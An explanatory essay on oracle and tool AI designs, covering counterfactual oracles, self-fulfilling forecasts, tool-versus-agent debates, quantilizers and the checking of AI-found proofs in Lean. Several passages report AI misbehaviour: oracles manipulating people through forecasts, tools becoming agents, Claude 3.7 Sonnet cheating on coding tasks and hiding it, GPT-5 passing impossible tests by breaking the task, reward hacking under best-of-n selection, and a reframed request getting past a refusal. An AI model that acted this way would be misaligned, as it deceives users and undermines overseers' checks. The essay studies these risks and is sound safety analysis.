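In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, proposed a design that removes the incentive for such predictions. In a counterfactual oracle, the system produces an answer and a random device then decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people see the answer, and the system gets no reward. With a small probability ε, the device hides the answer from everyone, and a program later scores it by comparing it with what happened.

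Write a for the answer, Y for what happens, and S(a, Y) for the score. The expected reward is

ε · E[S(a, Y) | the answer is hidden].

A hidden answer can't affect Y, so the system can raise its expected reward only by better predicting what Y will be if nobody reads the answer. ε multiplies the reward for every possible answer equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing this month, but if people read a forecast above 50%, its lenders will panic and it will certainly fail. Let Y be 1 if the company fails and 0 if it survives, and let a forecast a score 1 − (a − Y)². The table compares two forecasts, with ε = 1/100 for the counterfactual oracle.

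| Forecast | Chance of failure if people read it | Expected reward, ordinary oracle | Expected reward, counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.0010 |

The ordinary oracle earns the most reward by forecasting certain failure, and that forecast destroys the company. The counterfactual oracle would do badly with the same forecast, because it is rewarded only when the lenders haven't seen the forecast, and in those cases the company usually survives.

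The scoring has to be automatic, because a person who read the answer to grade it might act on it. The scoring also has to happen fairly soon. Everitt and colleagues note that nobody can wait 100 years to grade advice on the climate. If people can read a second oracle's answer to the same question, the first oracle will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

Hiding answers also has drawbacks. With ε at 1/100, a thousand questions produce only about ten scored answers, and people never see those ten. If the questions are about floods, about one warning in a hundred never reaches the town. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. People receive every real answer, but the system then depends on its model of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

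The design removes an incentive to manipulate people, but accurate answers can still cause harm. For example, a forecast of which electrical substations will fail in a storm is useful to a saboteur as well as a repair crew.

### When the truth depends on the answer

A counterfactual oracle is well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. For example, if the oracle predicts that a flood will drown 200 people, the town can evacuate so that nobody drowns and the prediction proves false.

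But the town may also want to know how many cars will be on the coast road once people hear the warning. The oracle would predict ordinary traffic, because it estimates what happens if its answer stays hidden, and in that case nobody evacuates. If people do read the answer, the estimate still holds only when reading it makes no difference to the outcome.

The problem is worse for recommendations. Suppose the ambulance manager asks for the best plan and scores it by the number of lives saved over the next year. The system is scored only when nobody sees its plan, and in that case the service carries on with route A. The second station and the plan to decline distant calls would both receive route A's score, so the scoring gives the system no incentive to recommend one over the other.

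In 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For instance, a company could ask what its engineers would write after a month on a problem. If the answer stays hidden, the engineers do the work and a program compares it with the oracle's answer. This could save a lot of time, but it rewards the oracle for predicting what the engineers would produce. If they would never have thought of the second station, a perfect prediction won't include it.

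Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it. An alternative is to ask for a probability p that remains correct after people have read it:

P(the event happens | people read p) = p.

Economists showed in the 1950s that a forecast can match the chance of an event even when the forecast affects that chance. If the chance changes smoothly with the forecast, a graph of one against the other must meet, at least once, the line where the two are equal.

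Several different forecasts may each be correct once people have reacted to them, though. In Heitzig's example, the founder of a startup asks how likely it is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 10% discourages everyone, so the chance of success becomes 10%. A forecast of 90% attracts enough money and effort to make the chance 90%. A forecast of 80% would also be correct, but only precariously. The oracle has to choose among these forecasts on grounds that the question doesn't supply, and its choice helps decide the startup's future.

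Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. In the simple version of the rule, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it gives no information, which is 40% in the example. It works out what the chance would become if people read "40%", then what it would become if they read that new number, and continues until the number settles. Here it settles at 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%". This version assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that people's reaction to a range never falls outside their reactions to the individual numbers in it.

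This removes the oracle's freedom to choose, but the founder never learns that 90% was possible. A wider version includes every self-fulfilling prediction, which gives a range of 10% to 90%. That range represents the optimistic outcome better but doesn't help her much in deciding whether to quit her job.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose an answer from a list that people wrote beforehand. A choice among k entries conveys at most log₂ k bits, which is 2 bits for four entries and about 10 bits for a thousand. People check every entry and keep only those they could accept even if the oracle chose them for the worst possible reason. If they judge correctly, every answer the oracle can give leads to an outcome they have already accepted.

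A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answers from a short list, and people read each answer before scoring it. The system can therefore learn from what happens when they act, for example by earning a reward for the lives saved when it recommends an ambulance route. A counterfactual oracle can't do this. A short list can still be unsafe, though. If the entries are "the company will fail" and "the company will survive", the oracle can choose the first and bankrupt the company by predicting its failure. The operators also need to score each answer separately, or the oracle could benefit from choosing a poor entry now to influence later questions.

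The oracle is less useful because it can only return solutions that someone has listed. Even if its world model included the second ambulance station, the best answer on the manager's list of routes would still be "route C".

Adding "none of these" to the list would help, because it lets the oracle signal that a better option exists without describing it. But that answer is hard to score, because the manager would learn it was right only after finding the second station some other way. The oracle might therefore get little useful feedback on it.

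Restricting the system to a list of answers limits its usefulness least when people can easily produce good candidates but have trouble choosing among them. Chemists screening a thousand known compounds for a new use may lose little by accepting only a name from their list. But if they need a molecule that nobody has made, a list of known compounds won't include it.

Operators might try to get longer answers by splitting them between several oracles, for example by having one supply the first five bits of a ten-bit answer and another supply the rest. Unless people can check each part separately, the parts may combine into a message that nobody approved. Splitting answers works best for problems that break into small pieces, each of which people can verify before moving on to the next.

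### Advice that both sides can read

None of these formats controls who reads the answer. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who feared such treatment and wanted to be prepared, it listed likely tactics with examples, which a bully could get by sending the same request.

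Their Theorem 2 shows that, under certain conditions, no wording of the answer can avoid this problem. It concerns a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A defender and an attacker both know the payoffs, and each chooses a strategy once, without seeing the other's choice. The theorem covers generic games, which include almost all zero-sum games but exclude those with certain exact ties between options. The attacker can solve only the problems that the defender can and those in a class that includes systems of linear equations, while the AI has no such limits.

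A player's best strategy here means the one with the best guaranteed result against any opponent, and it may involve choosing at random. The theorem states that the following can't all be true:

- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out their best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out theirs.
- The advice is public, along with everything needed to interpret it.

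In the proof, the attacker reads the same advice as the defender and can compute at least as much, so the attacker can work out the defender's best strategy whenever the defender can. The attacker then has to turn that strategy into an attack. Finding the best attack from scratch can be hard, in the technical sense that computer scientists doubt many processors working at once could greatly speed it up. But the defender's strategy shows which options matter, which leaves only a set of linear equations to solve.

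A small example shows this last step. A guard can watch one of two warehouses each night, and a thief raids one of them. The first contains goods worth $3 million and the second $1 million, and a raid fails if the guard is there. The guard's best strategy is to watch the first warehouse with probability 3/4, which makes the average loss $0.75 million wherever the thief goes. Once the thief knows that the guard uses both options, they need only the probability q of raiding the first warehouse that makes those options equally costly:

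3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

The thief should raid the cheaper warehouse three times out of four. Anyone could solve a game this small without help, but the same method works in games too large for either side to solve alone.

The theorem covers what the attacker can work out, not how much harm follows. A guard who takes the advice loses $0.75 million per raid on average, whatever the thief knows. Suppose the guard used to watch the first warehouse every night while the thief picked a warehouse by coin toss. The average loss was $0.5 million, so publishing the advice makes the guard worse off. If the guard had always watched the second warehouse instead, the average loss would have been $1.5 million, and the same advice would halve it.

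Any two of the three statements can hold together, as long as the attacker can't solve every game without help. The AI can advise the defender privately, publish advice that helps both sides, or give no advice. Mattsson and colleagues note that companies already give a form of private advice when they let some users try their most advanced models early. Private advice works only as well as the screening of those who receive it, since an attacker can pretend to be a defender if the advice is valuable enough.

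The zero-sum assumption gives "helpful" and "harmful" precise meanings, but it excludes most real conflicts. Thieves also want to avoid prison, and a ransomware gang and its victim may both prefer a quick settlement to a destroyed database. In such cases, deterrence and bargaining matter, and advice can leave both sides better off or worse off.

Even a competent AI that wants only to help the defender can then do harm. In one of their examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without an AI, the attacker can't tell which and makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If an AI can prove that the defender is strong, it will, and the defender then faces no attack and gets 3. But the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.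 The operators could prevent this by committing in advance never to reveal the defender's strength, as long as the attacker believes them.

When the two sides lack information rather than computing power, public advice can help the defender alone. In another of the paper's examples, there are four equally likely situations. The defender's choice alone decides the result in two of them, and the attacker's choice alone decides it in the other two. Each side wins half the time if neither knows which situation they are in, or if both do. If the AI publicly reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender wins three-quarters of the time.

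Mattsson and colleagues also asked Claude for advice that would help a worried employee only if that person was sincere. Claude replied that it couldn't guarantee this but could get close, and suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. A bully would gain little from these suggestions, but an employee who was really in trouble might still want the list of tactics.

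## Asking for a plan instead of a fact

The worried employee who asked Claude about a hostile coworker wanted to know what to do, and people often ask question-answering systems for advice. Limiting a system to answering questions restricts its search much less when the question asks for a plan. "Which of these three routes is fastest?" has three possible answers, but to answer "How can we stop people dying before help arrives?" the system has to search among all the things an ambulance service could do. If a plan has ten steps and each step can be any of 20 actions, there are 20¹⁰ possible plans, or about ten trillion. These include both the second station and the plan to decline distant calls.

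### The case for tools

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was studying how to give a very powerful AI agent safe goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that people might not need an agent. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P.

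The ambulance manager would do well with such a tool. Asked how to lower the mean response time, it would rank declining distant calls first, at six minutes, and opening a second station next, at seven. An agent would start declining calls, but a manager reading the list would presumably reject that plan and look into the station.

Karnofsky pointed out that most existing software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so programmers can leave the action out. He expected advanced AI to work the same way by default. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since it is only instructed to report which actions would make P large, not to make P large itself.

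Some people told Karnofsky that a system needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Others expected AI to become powerful by rewriting itself, which they thought would produce an agent. He answered that a tool could become a better tool through a set number of rounds of improvement. He took more seriously the worry that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought this called for security measures, because people in such a hurry were unlikely to use anyone's theory of safe goals.

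### Explaining a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. A programmer would have to specify how the system learns what its user wants, predicts the results of an action, finds good plans without checking all of them, and explains what it found. He borrowed an example from a reader to show how the explanation could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and ends their life. The disease is gone at no cost, and the report was accurate.

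Even an honest explanation may not help users judge a plan. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, too many for a person to check. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, its users may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

Stuart Armstrong also warned in *Tools versus agents* that the list of plans could be extremely long. For a goal like preventing human suffering, it might begin with many ways of killing everyone, and the good plans might never appear. The ambulance manager could face 500 variations on declining calls, sorted by distance or time of day, with the second station in 501st place. Armstrong acknowledged that such a list would still be valuable because it would show people that the objective was wrong before anyone acted on it. The manager could also ask for only the best plan of each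 kind.

Armstrong considered the summary nearly the whole problem. A realistic plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people would depend on the system to explain what those steps would do together. In the ambulance example, a summary that gives the mean as six minutes but omits that it covers only answered calls makes the deadliest plan look like the best. If programmers score summaries by whether people later agree that they were good, a plan that manipulates people into agreeing could get the highest score. Showing people several summaries and asking which is best wouldn't help, because they would need to know the plan's real effects to judge.

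He also argued that a tool would favor plans that people can't stop. If people saw that a plan would lead to murders, they would abandon it, so it would achieve nothing and rank low. Some readers suggested in comments that this depends on how the system scores plans. If it scores each plan by what would happen once people had read it, a more persuasive description raises the plan's score. This is the same incentive that leads an oracle to bankrupt a company by predicting its failure. The system could instead score each plan as if people would certainly carry it out, which is closer to what Karnofsky described. A murderous plan might then rank high, but people could see it and refuse.

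Scoring plans as if people will finish them also has a drawback, because some plans are terrible to abandon halfway. The system might tell the manager to sell the old station before building two new ones, ignoring the chance that the council cancels the project before they are built.

### Plans that use the AI

A planning tool looks for the best use of its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that the best plan for almost any goal would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated project that produces an agent as a side effect, or could require people to come back for advice so often that the tool was effectively in charge.

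One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, so a person who asks for a plan will get only a plan. The reply was that the plan could still be "build an agent". Somebody would have to accept that suggestion, which is a safeguard, but probably a weaker one now than in 2014. People now routinely hand tasks to AI agents, so the advice would no longer stand out.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned more generally that a powerful search returns whatever best meets the stated criterion, which may be radically different from what anyone intended, as with Layzell's evolved radios. Bostrom expected dangerously creative plans to appear once the software became capable enough, so a long record of harmless suggestions from weaker software is limited evidence about stronger software. He also thought an advanced search might plan its own work, for instance by trying to get more computing power,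 and so cause harm before anyone had read its answer.

Defenders of tools replied that these critics were imagining an opaque system. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* gave the example of a spam filter. Its thousands of settings mean little to a person, but engineers understand the method and know what to adjust when it fails. Another commenter answered that almost all the stronger methods of the time were harder to interpret than that. Language models have since made systems even harder to interpret. They can write out reasons for a plan, but people can't trace the plan through billions of parameters to check whether it was really chosen for those reasons.

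### Whether tools can compete

Even a safe tool may lose out to agents. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people mostly want results, not advice. Someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to arrive without driving. Human approval also limits speed. If approval takes a fraction h of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if staff approval takes half the time of each trade, better software can at most double a trading firm's speed.

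Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. Statisticians benefit similarly when they let a trial stop early, which often gives an answer with a fraction of the subjects a fixed design needs. Gwern offered a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It doesn't show that an agent will hold back when acting would harm somebody.

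Steven Byrnes defended research on question-answering systems, or oracles, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He assumed that a powerful, honest and safe oracle already existed, and asked whether competition would make it pointless. He argued that people could use its advice to design a better oracle, so its initial limits need not be permanent. Byrnes expected every safe design to have a more powerful, less safe rival, so humanity would at some point have to agree not to build certain systems. He thought a ban on doing anything except displaying pixels on a screen would be easier to verify than a limit on an agent's impact. He also hoped that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into an agent than to remove an agent's restraints.

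A commenter replied that companies would resist any such line, insisting that each profitable upgrade was still narrow AI. Byrnes had low confidence in his argument when he made it, and in 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

### How the predictions have fared

Early chatbots based on language models fit Karnofsky's description fairly well, since they answered questions and did nothing between messages. They were also far more general than the route planners and search engines he had used as examples, which counted against the expectation that general ability would require an agent.

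Developers then turned these models into agents, so Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the shift to user demand and investor enthusiasm. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. In 2026 OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

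The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Developers now use reinforcement learning, the method Gwern emphasized, to improve models' reasoning. But a model trained this way can still answer questions without acting, so methods developed for agents may improve tools too.

Karnofsky was right that people can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. The same language model can serve as a tool or an agent, depending on whether another program carries out the commands it writes. Unfortunately, this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, so Byrnes's technical barrier is low for any general-purpose model that people can connect to other software.

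Karnofsky's expectation that a tool would have no reason to mislead people has held up less well. It depended on programmers writing the system's instructions, but developers train language models and can't fully control what the training produces. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks against the wishes of its users and developers and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. The model was working as an agent, so the example doesn't directly test a system that only gives advice, though people get advice from the same models.

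### Searching less hard

People can also ask for a plan without asking for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the better plans in a trusted collection. The collection is a base distribution γ, which gives every plan a probability, such as the chance that a competent person would propose it. The system ranks the plans by a score U, keeps plans from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities.

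When q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice narrows to the highest-scoring plan with any base probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might return the rotten one every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan x. The plans it keeps have a total base probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. A plan that falls across the cutoff gets only what is left over, and the rest get nothing. So for every plan,

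Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the harm from plan x that the score leaves out, with c(x) never below zero. The expected harm is

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(x)·c(x).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of drawing a plan directly from the base distribution, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that amount. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why.

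With q = 1%, the limit is 100 times the base probability. A top-ranked plan with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 10% chance of being chosen (0.001/0.01 = 0.1). A plan with a base probability of 1 in a million has only a 0.01% chance, even if it has the highest score.

The bound is reassuring only when the base risk is low. If ordinary human plans had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a plan from a 1% quantilizer could have a chance as high as 1 in 10.

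### What happens to unusual solutions

Suppose the ambulance manager builds a base distribution from what other managers would propose: route A with probability 50%, route B 30%, route C 19%, a second station 0.9% and declining distant calls 0.1%. The system ranks these plans by mean response time, so declining calls comes first and the second station comes next. Using the invented figures from before, the expected results are:

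| Fraction q | Plan chosen | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Any, as other managers would choose | 2.4 |
| 10% | Route C (90%), second station (9%), decline calls (1%) | 6.5 |
| 1% | Second station (90%), decline calls (10%) | 10.6 |
| 0.2% | Second station (50%), decline calls (50%) | −3 |
| 0.1% | Decline calls (100%) | −20 |

With q at 1%, the quantilizer does much better than route C, which saves six lives, but at 0.1% it does as badly as an unrestricted search. *Embedded Agency* warns that reducing q can seem to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly all at once. A manager who reduced q in steps from 100% to 1% would see better average results at every step and might well keep going.

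The example works because other managers propose a second station nine times as often as they propose declining calls. If both plans had a base probability of 0.1%, and the difference went to route C, a 1% quantilizer would choose each 10% of the time and save 4.2 lives on average, fewer than route C alone. A quantilizer reduces the chance of choosing a rare plan whether the plan is brilliant or disastrous, so it is most useful when good plans are uncommon and terrible ones are much rarer.

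A person can recover some of the lost solutions by reading several draws instead of acting on one. If each draw has a 10% chance of being the second station, 20 draws have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including it. They are just as likely to include declining calls, so the manager has to tell the two apart. Choosing from several draws also weakens the guarantee, because a plan is up to 20 times as likely to appear in 20 draws as in one. Someone who always picked the worst plan of the 20 could cause up to 2,000 times the base level of harm.

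Even this is impractical for a solution with a base probability of one in a million, because the manager would need about 6,900 draws for a 50% chance of seeing it.

### Limits of the guarantee

Within its assumptions, the guarantee cannot be improved. According to Carey's essay *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under any given limit on how much a system may multiply a plan's base probability. A system that always picks the same plan can do much worse, because that plan might contain all the hidden harm.

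The important assumption is that the score never omits a benefit. If it does, the base distribution may look harmless only because a rare hidden benefit cancels a hidden harm. The quantilizer may then discard the beneficial plan and keep the harmful one. Carey showed that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with recordings of human play. In each task, a system that optimized the score found a trick, such as trapping a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks but clearly beat plain imitation on only one, in which a one-legged robot had to hop forward. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

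*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had better results in a simpler setting. It used a grid with up to four tiles worth 0.9 and one faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Standard learning methods could not overcome the faulty reward, but quantilizing helped. With four good tiles, an agent that picks one of the five high-scoring tiles at random and stays there earns 0.72 on average, not counting the time it takes to get there, while an agent that always chooses the highest displayed reward earns nothing.

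MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes one decision after another. If the system applies q = 1% separately to each of ten steps, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and a bound that large is useless. To avoid this, the system would have to sample whole plans instead of individual steps.

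LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One obstacle is finding a base distribution that people can trust. MIRI suggested that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a more dangerous optimizer if the base distribution gave that action a very low probability. A distribution based on how people work in 2026 would not give it such a low probability, since people now commonly delegate work to AI.

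### Choosing among a model's own answers

A rough version of this is easy to build with language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring program returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that every answer comes from the original model, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n samples, so its chance of being returned is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same upper bound as a 1% quantilizer that uses the model as its base distribution.

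Several methods are designed to make selection less vulnerable to a faulty score. One draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very weak preference for high scores lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varies the number of samples at random, so the only setting to adjust is the average number of samples.

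*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of answers that look atypical, because a scoring program may be accurate only on typical ones. This makes sense for school mathematics, one of the areas where the paper tested the method, because strange answers there are usually wrong. But if someone is looking for a solution nobody has thought of, the same penalty could remove the answers they need.

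The manager might gain more by improving the base distribution than by adjusting the selection. In the ambulance example with q held at 1%, raising the second station's base probability from 0.1% to 0.9% increased the expected number of lives saved from 4.2 to 10.6. The manager could try to do this by collecting proposals from other ambulance managers, and from fire services and delivery companies, which also decide where to put their depots.

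## Checking a solution nobody expected

Collecting unusual proposals helps the ambulance manager only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad. In the earlier example, letting the system look beyond the routes was worthwhile only if a reviewer had more than about a 76% chance of catching the plan to decline distant calls. That plan is easy to understand, but a more capable system might propose something whose merits its users can't judge at all.

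### Solutions people can't judge in advance

Yudkowsky calls a system cognitively uncontainable when people can't foresee its strategies, usually because it is better at the task than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. But a less competent system can also be unpredictable, according to Arbital, if it searches among options that people have trouble exploring. Layzell's evolved radios are an example.

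A second ambulance station is easy to appreciate once somebody mentions it. In strong cognitive uncontainability, people wouldn't recognize the solution even if they saw it, because it depends on facts they don't know. LessWrong gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder, or sending a stream through the living room. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until somebody explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

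People who can't evaluate a design can often still evaluate its results. This person could have somebody build the machine, stand in front of it, and feel the cold air within minutes, without learning any physics.

But nobody could learn everything the machine does just by feeling the cold air. Many twentieth-century air conditioners used refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Chemists had introduced these around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic ones, and nobody recognized the danger until the 1970s.

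How far people can trust a surprising solution depends on how they can check it. Some answers are easy to verify. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, and a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. A new drug has to be tested in an experiment, and a refrigerant's effect on the atmosphere may become clear only after decades of use.

### Answers that are easy to verify

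Anyone can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without knowing how a system found them. Many software bugs can be checked in a similar way, because an input that makes a program misbehave is good evidence of a bug, however strange the input looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs. Claude Mythos 5 searched the original code for inputs that would trigger them. The researchers then ran each input through the program before and after the official repair, and counted a success if the results differed.

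This check doesn't cover the reasoning behind the input. The researchers assumed that reasoning was correct whenever the input worked. A failed search also doesn't show that a program has no bugs, because most programs accept too many inputs to try them all.

An easy check can also share a flaw with the answer. Computer algebra programs typically give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). The usual check is to differentiate the answer, which gives

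(n + 1)xⁿ/(n + 1) = xⁿ,

so the formula seems correct. But if n is −1, the formula divides by zero, and the right answer for positive x is ln x. The check misses this because canceling n + 1 also assumes that it isn't zero.

A theorem prover would not cancel n + 1 without a proof that it is not zero. Sarma and Hay note that writing such proofs was often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics, so people mainly used provers for critical software and hardware. AI systems have since made these proofs much easier to write.

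### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians needed help checking proofs before AI began writing them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, using hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

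Lean, a programming language from Microsoft, is now a common tool for checking proofs. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is well suited to solutions nobody expected because the check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anybody understands it.

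The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 give full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

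OpenAI withdrew three of roughly 400 manuscripts without code, but that count may understate the errors because people had barely begun to read them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, of which seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal check. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

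Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not check its main result. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

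### Errors in the statement

A formal statement can also be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would not accept a proof of it.

That mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the problem. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

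Complicated definitions make such errors harder to find. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a type of algebraic structure. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, Lean's carefully checked main library. Xena reports no known case of anyone claiming to have carefully checked all the crucial definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a random error in such an intricate theorem would probably make it false. This argument is weaker if the error makes the theorem easier to prove.

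It is weaker still if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A system scored on whether Lean accepts its work could pass by proving something easier, much as GPT-5 passed impossible programming tests by violating the task description. It was therefore important that people wrote the goal when Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that this one-line statement was the only mathematics people wrote. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's work and proved the theorem in eleven days. An error in an intermediate statement could waste time but couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel checks that the goal follows.

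The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus short proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls worries that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of doing the mathematics, but had not seen an agent try unless asked to. The best protection is to run the proof through several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

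In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes is too much for any human to digest. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. The code depends directly only on Mathlib. The organizations used several checkers, including two that have been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

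A valid proof of the right theorem may still differ from its explanation in ordinary language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone learning the method from the paper might therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

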